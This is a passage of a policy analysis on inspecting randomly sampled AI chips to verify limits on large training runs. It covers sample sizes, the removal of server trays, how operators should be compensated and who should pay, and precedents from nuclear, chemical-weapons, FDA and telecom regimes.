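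The end-of-2025 figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a data page updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept that pace through 2026, the stock will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, well above the 30 million in Shavit's worldwide example.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest language models has also grown, by about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers now disclose less about their training, so larger runs have probably taken place.

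The next table applies Shavit's formula, with a 90% chance of detection, to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. It treats every chip as an H100.

| Size of run to catch | H100s needed to finish it in a year | Chips sampled worldwide each year | Cost if none come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^25 operations | 314 | About 154,000 | $4.6 billion |
| About 10^26 operations | About 4,000 | About 12,000 | $360 million |
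| 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) | About 15,900 | About 3,100 | $92 million |

With a stock of 53 million chips, the samples and costs would be about 2.6 times as large. The verifier would then take about 409,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10^25 operations, and about 8,100 to catch one the size of Grok 4.

The number of chips taken therefore depends heavily on whether the limit rises with the industry. A rule on runs the size of Grok 4 would take about 15 chips a year from an operator with 100,000 H100s. If governments instead feared a particular ability, such as help with building weapons, the limit might have to stay where it was, or fall as developers learned to reach that ability with less computing. In 2023, Shavit expected the sample for a fixed ability to grow as chips got faster, but thought a verifier could catch runs near the frontier with few samples for the foreseeable future.

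Two features of real fleets alter these figures:

- Operators don't use their chips at full speed. Shavit's formula credits the operator with perfect efficiency, but a real run needs more chips than that and is easier to catch.
- Fleets mix old and new chips. A run that needs 15,900 H100s would need only about 6,900 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, so a verifier that gave every serial number an equal chance would be less likely to find one. It could choose faster chips more often, but these are usually the more expensive ones.

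Sampling covers only registered chips, so a verifier could inspect every one of them and still miss a run that uses unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million units in its data to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

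### Comparison with chips that fail anyway

Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate for failed GPUs of about 0.45% a year, which would be about 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000.

One sample of 299 chips a year is about two-thirds of that number, Shavit's 771 is 1.7 times that number, and a sample of 2,995 is nearly seven times. An operator with 5,000 chips would expect to replace 22 or 23 after failures, but inspections to a 1% standard would take 290, about 13 times as many. Avellar and Grunewald are right that inspections would add only a small fraction to existing replacements if the verifier is looking for a very large run, or draws a small sample from all operators' chips combined. Under stricter standards, inspections would take more chips than failures do.

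The failure rate is uncertain because it comes from only 1,056 of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs. That is about five replacements a year, so a few more or fewer would change the rate a lot. Newer chips run hotter and may fail at a different rate.

Fleet growth may be a better comparison for the largest companies. A fleet that triples in a year, as the world's stock did in 2025, grows by about 0.3% a day. Losing 299 of 100,000 chips would set such a fleet back by one day, and losing 2,995 would set it back by about ten. This assumes the operator can buy replacements when it needs them, but Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

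### Removing one chip may mean removing a tray

All these figures are based on the assumption that staff can remove chips individually. They can do this with accelerators on plug-in cards, and technicians can also detach a single H100 module from its usual eight-chip board. But the servers that Shavit expected operators to ship hold several chips each, and in newer systems the chips are more tightly integrated.

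NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 GPUs from the Blackwell generation, which Epoch AI estimates made up most of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. The rack holds 18 compute trays, each with two boards, and each board has two GPUs and a CPU fixed to it. To send one GPU to a laboratory, the operator would have to give up at least a board, and sending the whole tray would probably be simpler.

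If a verifier picked 299 GPUs at random from a fleet of 100,000, nearly all would be in different trays. The operator would have to remove about 298 trays containing some 1,190 GPUs, or 1.2% of its fleet. The GPUs alone would be worth about $36 million, four times the value of the 299 selected. Even if laboratory staff examined only one GPU in each tray, the operator would have the same reasons to distrust the other three, which would have been out of its sight for just as long.

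A verifier couldn't count on taking fewer trays by examining all four GPUs in each. An operator that ran a forbidden training job would probably use whole trays and racks, so a tray's four GPUs would either all be bad or all be good. Examining the other three would add almost nothing, and the verifier would still need nearly 300 trays. If the bad chips were scattered at random, 75 trays would be enough, but the verifier can't know in advance how they are spread, so it would have to plan for the larger number.

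Removing a tray could also interrupt work on the rest of the rack, because its 72 GPUs are designed to work together. The 299 sampled GPUs would fall in about 269 racks, which hold 19% of the fleet. If the verifier took every tray on the same day, the operator might have to pause work on all of these racks until it had fitted replacements. Drawing the sample over several months would avoid pausing so many at once.

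### How many of the sampled chips would be destroyed?

The verifier could check the serial numbers and attestation of all 299 sampled chips and X-ray them, then destroy only a few by delayering. But if the laboratory delayered 30 chips and found nothing, the verifier could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one chip in ten in the fleet had an alteration that delayering alone can reveal. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% had one, the verifier would need the laboratory to delayer all 299.

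Finding a flaw in the chip's design takes far fewer chips. If a state had colluded with its chipmaker to build the same flaw into every chip of a model, the number needed would not grow with the size of the fleet. Even the fast delayering method that Baker and colleagues describe, which uses about 100 copies of the chip, would cost only around $3 million for each chip model, and the verifier would not have to repeat it every year for the same model.

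A verifier could therefore destroy few chips by using delayering mainly to check designs and cheaper methods to look for tampering with individual chips. This carries some risk, because a skilled attacker might make a change that only delayering can reveal. Destroying fewer chips also would not reduce the loss to an operator that refuses to take back any chip that has been out of its sight.

### The cost of replacing every chip

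The largest possible bill would come if the security features built into a whole generation of chips turned out to be unreliable. Sampling helps a verifier find exceptions among chips it mostly trusts, but in this case every chip would have the same weakness. Baker and colleagues warn that the insecure chips might then have to be replaced, and they calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

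At the same price, replacing all 20 million H100-equivalents in the 2025 stock would cost $600 billion. The real cost would be lower, because new chips provide more computing power for the money, an improvement Epoch AI puts at about 30% a year. Epoch AI also expects spending on AI chips and data centres to reach a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. Even $600 billion would equal only about seven months of spending at that rate.

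Governments would have cheaper options. Baker and colleagues point out that some versions of the network monitors and power meters discussed earlier could be added to existing chips, so the verifier would not have to rely on the chips' own security. Governments could also require secure designs only in new chips. If the stock kept tripling every year, the 2025 chips would be about a ninth of it after two years. But Shavit notes that unmonitored older chips set a minimum size for the training runs a verifier can reliably detect. With 20 million H100-equivalents outside the system, that minimum would be far above the limits in these examples.

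## What should the operator be paid, and who should pay?

An honest operator that loses a chip to an inspection should get an equivalent working chip within days, or enough money to buy one. Either way, it should also get a fixed sum for labour and lost time. Cash is a poor substitute while AI chips are scarce, because the operator may wait months for a new one. Under a treaty, the operator's government could pay promptly and reclaim the money from a common fund, which a small levy on chip sales could finance.

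*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes closest in the verification literature to a payment proposal. It suggests that governments may buy broken AI chips at a reduced price, to certify their destruction and stop anyone repairing them for use in an unmonitored facility. It does not cover working chips that inspectors take from an operator that has followed the rules.

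### What the operator loses

The chip is usually the largest loss, but the wait for a replacement can be expensive too. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a vendor's compilation, puts lead times for some of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs at three to seven months in early 2026. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip in constant use at that rate would earn about $6,000 in three months and $14,000 in seven, before electricity and other running costs. A seven-month wait could cost the operator nearly half of the chip's $30,000 price.

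Removing one chip may also stop others from working. If one missing H100 kept its whole eight-chip board idle, the operator would lose about $530 a day in rent until staff fitted a replacement. Staff also have to remove and pack the chip and test the server afterwards, but a few hours of labour cost little compared with the chip.

The operator may also lose its warranty. A manufacturer is unlikely to honour the warranty on a chip whose package a laboratory has opened, and a second-hand replacement may come without one. In October 2026 a seller in China offered used servers with NVIDIA's older A100 chip for 1.16 million yuan each, tested but without a warranty, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million*. The payer could ask the manufacturer to extend the original warranty to the replacement, or add the cost of cover to the payment.

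A chip is also worth more in a working data centre than in a warehouse. *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), by Barkr, a company that values collateral for lenders, argues that appraisers undervalue an installed chip when they ignore the power supply, cooling and network around it. Inspectors take only the chip, so the operator keeps paying for a slot that earns nothing.

### Five ways to value the same chip

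A payer could base compensation on the purchase price, the book value (the purchase price minus depreciation in the company's accounts), the second-hand price, the cost of a replacement or the income the chip would have earned. These give very different sums. Suppose an operator bought an H100 for $30,000 in December 2023 and inspectors permanently take it in December 2026.

The example sets the second-hand price at the middle of the $25,000 to $30,000 range that Barkr reported for used H100s in April 2026. The replacement is a B200, a Blackwell chip. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* puts a typical eight-GPU B200 server at about $450,000, or $56,000 per GPU. The lost income is based on the assumption that customers would have rented the chip 80% of the time for three more years.

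| Basis | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | What the operator paid in 2023 | $30,000 |
| Book value | Half the price left after three years of a six-year life | $15,000 |
| Second-hand price | Middle of Barkr's range | $27,500 |
| Replacement cost | One GPU's share of a new B200 server | $56,000 |
| Lost income | $2.74 an hour for 21,024 hours | $57,600 before running costs |

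If inspectors kept 299 such chips, paying the operator for them would cost about $4.5 million at book value or $16.7 million at the price of new B200s.

The purchase price is easy to prove with an invoice, but it doesn't reflect the chip's age, and paying it would reward operators that overpaid. Used H100s sold for more than $40,000 at the peak of the shortage in late 2023, according to Barkr. An operator that bought one then would get at least $10,000 more than another operator with an identical chip.

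Book value depends on the owner's accounting policy. Most large companies spread the cost of a chip evenly over the years they expect to use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google moved to six years and Meta to five and a half, though Amazon later returned to five for some of its servers. The example chip would have a book value of $12,000 if its cost were spread over five years, and zero if it were spread over three. The operator would need to spend the same amount to get back to work in either case.

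Paying replacement cost overcompensates the operator if the replacement is much better than the chip they lost. Barkr cites NVIDIA benchmark results in which a B200 trains a large language model about twice as fast as an H100. Half the price of a B200 is $28,000, almost the same as the second-hand price of an H100.

That agreement depends partly on whether the payer compares chips by speed or by memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubles every 1.43 years, while their release price doubles about every five. At those rates, after three years a buyer could get the same speed for about 35% of the original price, or $10,600. But memory capacity doubles only about every 3.3 years, so the same amount of memory would cost about 80% of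 the original price. Memory often limits how fast a chip can answer users' questions. The H200, which has more memory than the H100 but similar speed, may sell for twice as much second-hand, according to Barkr. A fair replacement would therefore have to match the lost chip in both speed and memory.

Lost income is the hardest amount to estimate because it depends on three years of future rents and costs. The $57,600 would fall to about $15,600 if running the chip cost $2 an hour. The market price of a used chip already reflects the income it could earn, so an operator that received both that price and three years of rent would be compensated twice. The operator should get rent only for the time before a replacement is working.

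The operator should be paid the cost of buying, delivering and installing an equivalent working chip, with a separate payment for the rent lost while waiting for it. For an H100 in late 2026, the first payment would probably be $25,000 to $30,000.

### How far can a payer trust the prices?

Second-hand prices for some chips are unreliable. In April 2026 Barkr put used A100s at $10,000 to $15,000, while Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) put them at $2,800 to $4,500. The chips may have differed in memory and condition, but a payer could not fairly choose between those ranges without records of completed sales. Advertised prices are little help. Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* reports that in October a reseller listed 9,600 A100s from a dismantled supercomputer for $59.7 million, about $6,200 each including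 the racks and other processors. The listing ended without a confirmed sale.

Newer chips do not always depreciate in the usual way. Barkr reports that GPUs generally lose 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year and then hold their value for two to four years. But Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that used B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price in autumn 2026. A treaty with a fixed depreciation rate would have underpaid B200 owners.

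Investors and technology companies also disagree about how many years an AI chip stays useful. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) describes the main dispute. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips last. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now puts a chip's useful life at eight years or more instead of four, though his company benefits if buyers believe him.

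The evidence from 2026 favours the longer lives. Google retired its last P100 chips after nine years and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, and neither did so because the chips had stopped working (Zeoli 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). In October, rents for every GPU that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tracked were 9% to 143% higher than six-year straight-line depreciation would predict, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rajgopal cautions that an old chip that still works may not have earned enough to justify its cost.

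Demand could also fall again. In December 2025 H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that rents had fallen almost to the cost of running the chips. Ten months later the rental price was about 30% higher. Paying the operator the market price on the day of the inspection avoids having to predict how long the chip would have lasted.

The payment depends heavily on the valuation date. Tunguz (2026) reports that the rent of a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks of spring 2026. The choice of price measure also matters. In the week when H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, the median advertised price was $3.53. The rules should therefore name one index and one valuation date before inspections begin. S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for power and gas, now assesses US rents daily for the H100,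 H200, B200 and B300. Its figures could be used to settle claims for lost time, but they do not cover purchase prices.

A government's own policies can also change the price it would have to pay for chips. In November 2026 the US began requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. Sellers then offered thousands of B300s, and the hourly rent on one index fell from $7.72 to $7.19, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. If the same government took chips for inspection, it should pay the price from before it announced the rule.

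Prices also differ between countries. In September an H200 cost 420,000 yuan (about $62,500 at 6.72 yuan to the dollar) in Shenzhen and $53,500 in Hong Kong, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000*. US export controls make some chips scarce in China, and *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that the price of five-year-old A100 servers there had tripled. A payment based on US prices would not buy a replacement in Shenzhen, but a verifier would be unlikely to agree to pay black-market prices, which include a premium for smuggling.

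### Paying with a chip instead of cash

Keeping a pool of replacement chips ready for operators avoids most of these arguments. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a reserve stock for export checks that would only lend chips, but a similar stock could permanently replace chips that come back damaged or that the operator refuses to reinstall.

A replacement chip is better than cash when operators can't buy one quickly or when prices are rising fast. An operator that received $27,500 on the day of the inspection might have to pay $35,000 for an equivalent chip three months later, and it would have lost the income from the original chip in the meantime. With a pool of replacement chips, the payer bears that risk. Cash is better for an operator that was about to retire the chip or already keeps enough spares.

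The size of the pool depends on how long each chip stays out of it. In one of the examples above, a verifier takes about 63 chips a month from a fleet of 100,000. If it kept them all and needed seven months to buy new stock, it would have to hold about 440 chips, worth $13 million. If operators took their own chips back after a week, a pool of about 15 would be enough. Returning chips safely therefore cuts the cost of the pool as well as the compensation.

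The pool must also match what operators have installed. An H100 cannot replace one GPU in a Blackwell rack, so the pool would need whole boards or trays of each common model. Those models would change every year or two, leaving the pool with surplus ageing stock that the payer could sell. Barkr's early data suggest that complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, so the payer should buy and sell whole servers where possible.

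Not every operator would accept a chip from the pool. If the verifier stored the replacements, an operator that feared implants in its returned chip would have the same reason to distrust them. There are several other possible suppliers:

- The operator could keep its own spares, bought through its usual supplier, and the payer could refund the cost. The verifier would never touch them. This is the safest choice for the operator, and large data centres already keep spares for chips that fail.
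- The manufacturer could ship replacements from ordinary stock. It should not know which operator will receive which chip, because a manufacturer working with a hostile state could then target one customer.
- An international body could hold sealed stock under the watch of both sides and let the operator choose chips at random. This would suit small operators that can't afford spares.
- A broker could find older models that factories no longer make. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a marketplace that opened in July and had received requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. But a used chip has its own unknown history, so it does little for an operator worried about implants.

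If Cankaya is right about foreign-made chips, a Chinese operator could fully trust neither the American chip it lost nor an American replacement. It needs a replacement no riskier than the original, such as a chip chosen at random from ordinary stock.

Export law could still block the delivery of replacement chips. If the US barred sales of a chip model to China, nobody could lawfully ship a replacement there, and each inspection would leave China with fewer advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the inspections were meant to do this. A treaty would need a standing licence that let an operator receive one replacement for each registered chip it gave up.

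Spare chips also concern the verifier, because the operator could use them for computing. Spares would have to appear in the chip registry, and inspectors should be able to draw their serial numbers too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes entrances that both sides watch, so that chips cannot enter or leave a data centre unnoticed. Guards there could record each replacement as it arrived and check that the old chip had left.

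### Could operators cheat for the money?

Any payment above a chip's real value gives the operator a reason to hand over its worst chips. Random selection by serial number removes most of the opportunity to do so, because the operator doesn't choose which chips go. Suppose an operator kept 100 dead chips on the registry, hoping to sell them to the verifier at full price. If inspectors drew 299 chips from a fleet of 100,000, they would get 0.3 of the dead ones on average. The expected gain would be about $9,000 a year, which is not worth the risk of an investigation.

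After the draw, the operator could gain by putting the requested serial number on a failing chip and keeping the good one, a form of the label fraud that Avellar and Grunewald warn about. Shavit's inspectors first match the serial number, but that would not expose a careful swap, so the inspector should also request attestation. Short deadlines and watched entrances make it hard to bring in a substitute.

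An operator might also claim that a selected chip had just failed. The verifier should collect it anyway and pay the lower price for broken chips. That price must stay below what the chip would sell for if it worked, or owners of old chips would gain by breaking them. A payer could easily get this wrong, given the $2,800 and $15,000 estimates for a used A100.

The verifier can compare operators' claims with real failure rates. Zeoli's breakdown of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications' replacement figures gives annual rates of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s. These rates come from only six replaced cards, so the verifier should use them to decide which operators to question, not as proof of fraud. Warranty schemes are also open to abuse. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that users can deliberately cause memory errors in some NVIDIA workstation GPUs, and a GPU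 with enough such errors qualifies for replacement.

Operators could also exaggerate their losses from the wait. A confidential contract with one customer might be worth far more than the market rent, and the verifier could not easily check its value. A fixed daily rate for each chip model, taken from the agreed index, would stop most of these disputes. It would underpay a few operators with unusually valuable work, but they could protect themselves by keeping spare chips.

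### Underpayment and operators that break the rules

One could argue that operators should be paid nothing. An operator that lost 299 of its 100,000 chips would lose 0.3% of its hardware, which is within the 1% that Cankaya considers the ideal limit for verification costs. Regulators could treat that loss as an ordinary cost of running a large data centre.

The argument is weaker for small operators. If the payer uses book value, it pays $12,500 less per chip than the second-hand price in the example above. Spread over the whole fleet, that shortfall is about $37 a chip each year for the operator with 100,000 chips, but about $725 a chip for an operator with 5,000 chips that loses 290 of them. The small operator saves this amount on every chip it keeps off the registry, and it would have good reason to delay shipments, challenge each draw in court or lobby against the rules. Inspections depend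 on owners reporting their chips honestly, so a payment scheme that penalises owners for registering chips weakens the inspections it is meant to support.

If operators were paid nothing, the verifier would also have no reason to spare chips. A laboratory that could either scan a chip carefully for a week or delayer it quickly would tend to delayer it, because the operator would bear the loss either way.

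An operator that has broken the rules should not profit from the inspection, so the payer should withhold compensation for a chip that proves a breach. It is hard to decide when a breach is proven because, as Cankaya points out, a mismatch in the data could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Both sides need to agree on a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was due to error or malice. Until there is a finding, a neutral third party could hold the money in escrow. If the verifier pays the compensation, it should not make the final decision alone, because it would save money each time it found a breach.

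The chips' owner may also not be the company that broke the rules. If an AI developer secretly trained a forbidden model on rented chips, the cloud company that owned them might have done nothing wrong. The payer should compensate the cloud company and recover the money from the developer, unless the cloud company knew about the training or ignored obvious warnings, in which case it should get nothing.

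### Who should pay?

The simplest arrangement is for the verifier to pay, since it decides how many chips to take and how many to destroy. This works well for a national regulator that takes a few hundred chips a year, but an ordinary agency's budget could not cover a large programme. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS, the US export-control agency, for the 2027 fiscal year. With the 2025 stock of chips, replacing every chip taken in a worldwide search for training runs of about 10^26 operations would cost $360 million a year, rising to $4.6 billion for runs ten times smaller. An agency with a fixed budget would have to inspect fewer chips than it needed to. Between rival states, legislators might also refuse to send public money to the other side's companies.

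The operator's own state could pay instead. It signed the treaty, it has legal and tax relations with the operator, and it gains nothing if its own companies inflate their claims. An operator may also find it easier to claim from its own government than from a rival's. But the inspecting state would pay nothing and might take more chips than it needed. To discourage this, the two states could agree to take similar numbers of chips from each other, although the one with more AI chips would usually have to give up more of them for the same assurance.

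A treaty fund could divide the cost among states by a formula agreed in advance. It could also maintain the price index, employ independent valuers and hold disputed payments in escrow. But states pay their contributions late or withhold them during disputes, when inspections matter most.

A levy on chip sales would give the fund a steadier income. NVIDIA's data-centre business earned $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, or about $300 billion a year. A levy of 0.12% on those sales would raise $360 million, and 1.5% would raise $4.6 billion. With the larger stock of chips expected by the end of 2026, the rates would have to rise to about 0.3% and 4%. Buyers would pay most of the levy through higher prices, with the largest buyers paying the most. However, the money would come mainly from the few countries where chipmakers are based, so China would need to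 collect an equal levy on its own chips. Sales may also fall just as the fund needs more money.

Insurance suits small, unpredictable losses. If a verifier drew 299 chips from a combined registry of one million, each chip would have a 0.03% chance of selection, and a fair premium on a $30,000 chip would be about $9 a year before the insurer's costs. An operator with 5,000 chips could pay about $45,000 a year, and the insurer would cover the loss if many of its chips were drawn. But if inspectors took 290 of its chips every year, the premium would be close to their full value of $8.7 million, because the loss would be almost certain. Insurers already share some risk in this market. For example, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, backs Barkr's warranties on its GPU valuations. Standard property policies often exclude seizure by a government, so governments would probably have to arrange the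 cover or guarantee it.

In a domestic scheme, the regulator should pay, because the sums are manageable and paying gives it a reason to use the least destructive check. Under a treaty, the operator's own state should pay within a fixed number of days and reclaim the money from a fund financed by the levy. The fund should cover an agreed number of chips a year. If the verifier wants more without evidence of a breach, it should pay for the extra chips.

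## What have other regimes paid owners in similar cases?

Governments have often paid for property that they took, tested or destroyed to enforce a rule, though never for AI chips. Two US laws are the most useful precedents. Under one, the government pays small phone and internet companies to destroy Chinese network equipment. Under the other, it is liable for harm done by international chemical weapons inspectors. But in nearly every precedent, the owner either would have been glad to get its property back or lost something that the authorities considered dangerous. Neither is true of an operator that gets back a working chip but no longer trusts it.

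| Regime | Who pays | How the payer sets the value | What happens to the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, for extra sampling and for unusual costs it has agreed to | Actual expenses | Inspectors take small samples |
| Chemical weapons inspections in the US | The US government, which then tries to recover the money abroad | A court decides | Samples may not leave the country for analysis |
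| US import samples | The Food and Drug Administration, if the sample passes | What the importer paid | The laboratory tests it |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | The US government | Reasonable cost of removal, replacement and disposal | The phone company has to destroy it |
| Culled farm animals | The government that orders the cull | Market value or fixed rates | Vets or contractors kill the animals |
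| Russian weapons uranium | A US company that resold it | A contract price, reviewed at intervals | Russia diluted it into reactor fuel |

### Paying for what inspectors request

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the IAEA's model text for inspection agreements with states without nuclear weapons. Under this text, the IAEA and a member state each pay their own costs, with two exceptions. The IAEA refunds "extraordinary expenses" that the state or a company incurs because of a specific IAEA request, if the IAEA agreed to do so beforehand. It also pays for any additional measuring or sampling that inspectors request, whether or not it agreed in advance. A state outside the IAEA gets only the first refund and has to cover the IAEA's inspection costs in full.

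The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extends both promises to private companies. Under its *Expenses* rule, the NRC tells companies which extraordinary costs the IAEA has agreed to refund and how to document an inspector's request, and helps them get the money.

This would work well for a data centre's smaller costs, such as technicians' time and shipping, but badly for the chips themselves. Random sampling would be routine under an AI agreement, so an operator might struggle to show that the loss of a chip was "extraordinary" or the sampling "additional". The model text also does not specify whether the cost of sampling includes the value of the material taken. This matters little for a tiny uranium sample, but the value of a $30,000 chip would be nearly all of the operator's claim.

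Under the model text, international law governs damage claims between the IAEA and the state, and an arbitration panel can settle disputes. A company has no claim of its own under this clause, so it would have to persuade its government to bring one.

### A government that answers for foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants. It also exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff leak a company's secrets, so a company that lost a valuable formula this way would have to seek compensation from someone else.

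The 1998 US act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets owners sue the US government if an OPCW inspector takes their property without just compensation or commits some other legal wrong against them. The liability section, which appears in the U.S. Code beside *Executive Order 13128* (1999), treats the inspector's act as an act of the United States for a public purpose. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody may sue a state without its consent.

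This is the arrangement recommended above for a chip treaty, and it spares the company from suing an international body that enjoys immunity.

Two features would need changing for chips. The first is that an owner must give a year's notice before filing a claim for taken property in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the US government. The State Department spends that year seeking redress through diplomacy. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, an H100 in constant use would earn about $24,000 in a year, before running costs. That is nearly the chip's second-hand price, so waiting a year for payment could almost double an operator's loss.

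The second feature is how the government recovers its money. The act requires sanctions of at least ten years, including an asset freeze and a ban on loans from US banks, on any foreign inspector whose conduct made the United States liable. Foreign companies that knowingly helped to leak secrets face the same sanctions, and governments that did so face similar sanctions for at least five years. The president can waive the sanctions on governments, and the United States may suspend any of the sanctions after full repayment.

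These penalties might deter spies, but a government can owe compensation for a lawful taking. If Congress copied the section for chips, an inspector who delayered a chip exactly as the treaty allowed could face ten years of sanctions. A chip law would have to reserve sanctions for theft and sabotage and compensate owners for ordinary losses.

### When does US law require payment?

The 1998 act lets owners go to court, but it does not define a taking. The definition comes from the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts usually measure compensation by fair market value.

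The Supreme Court applied this rule to movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal scheme to support raisin prices had required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The court held that the government had to pay for the raisins, even though growers kept a right to a share of any profit from selling them. Permanently taking chips from an operator the verifier does not suspect looks much like the raisin scheme.

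The government usually owes nothing when it destroys property that threatens others. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards, and the state did not have to pay for the lost value of the trees. A chip that an operator had altered to hide a forbidden training run would probably fall under this rule.

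Seized evidence is a harder case for operators. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), federal agents had seized about $150,000 worth of medicines as evidence against a pharmacy. The medicines belonged to an innocent wholesaler and expired while the government held them. A federal appeals court refused to order payment because the government had seized them to enforce criminal law, not for public use. A government could argue that sampled chips are evidence too. The operator's best reply would be that agents in that case were investigating a particular crime, whereas random sampling takes chips from owners whom nobody suspects.

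A government might also require operators to surrender chips as a condition of a licence to run a large data centre. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had to pay farms if it let union organisers onto their land. It added that the government may generally require access for inspections in return for a permit or licence. That would cover a visit to read serial numbers. Giving up a chip permanently is a much larger demand than allowing an inspection, and courts have not ruled on anything like it.

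An honest operator in the United States would therefore have a strong but untested claim for a chip that the government kept or destroyed. Its claim would be weak if inspectors returned the chip in working order and the operator chose not to reinstall it. The government could point out that it had given the property back and that the owner's own suspicion caused the loss. Operators outside the United States that handed chips to US officials could not count on the Fifth Amendment. The loss of a returned chip that its owner no longer trusts is the most distinctive loss in chip inspections, and constitutional law is least likely to cover it, so a statute or treaty would have to provide for it.

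### Paying only for samples that pass

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes samples of imported goods such as food and medicines. It pays for every sample that complies with the law, according to *Payment for samples* in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. If a sample fails, the FDA pays nothing, even if the owner later fixes the problem and the FDA releases the goods. The rule on imported electronic products that emit radiation sets the same condition, according to FindLaw's *Payment for samples*.

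According to FDA's *Payment for Import Samples*, the agency refunds importers what the goods cost them, not their market value, and only for the amount it collects. If it takes one pound from a 20-pound bag, it pays for one pound.

Each part of the rule would have a different effect on chips:

- Refusing to pay for failed samples suits chips, as argued above, but the payer then saves money by finding fault. With food the saving is trivial, but with an H100 it is about $27,500, so the laboratory that tests the chip should not belong to the body that pays for it.
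- Paying the importer's cost works for goods bought a few weeks earlier, but not for chips that have been running for years.
- Paying only for the amount collected would leave out the neighbouring chips. In the earlier example of Blackwell racks, a draw of 299 GPUs meant removing about 1,190. The FDA's approach would pay for a quarter of them.

EU law focuses more on charging companies whose products fail. Regulation 2019/1020, the main law on checking products already on sale, allows member states to let their authorities charge a company whose product breaks the rules for the costs of the case, which can include testing and storage. A chip verifier could likewise charge a proven cheat for the laboratory work, and delayering a chip could cost far more than the chip itself. The regulation leaves it to national law whether an owner gets paid for a sample that passes.

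The same regulation lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity and take them apart. Buying anonymously avoids most of the problems described so far, because the seller gets the market price, nobody has to value the sample, and the seller cannot prepare a special one. A chip verifier could buy from ordinary dealers this way to check a chip's design, but these purchases would not reveal tampering after delivery.

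### Destroying equipment that a government distrusts

In the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the US Congress told the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to reimburse companies for removing, replacing and disposing of equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The government regarded the makers as a security risk, so nobody had to show that a particular device contained an implant.

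Owners in the FCC's rip-and-replace program have to make their old equipment permanently inoperable and may not transfer working equipment to foreign companies, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021). They have to arrange the destruction and keep proof of it. They must also keep their records for at least ten years after the last payment and may have to repay everything if they break the rules, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026).

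The FCC's reimbursement programme pays for a working replacement, regardless of the old equipment's value. The *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) describes how reviewers judge whether a cost was reasonable. They ask whether companies normally incur it when making such a change, how it compares with the price of alternatives, and what the new equipment can do that the old could not. They also check each claim against a published price catalogue. A chip scheme could use the same tests to avoid paying for a B200 when the operator had lost an H100.

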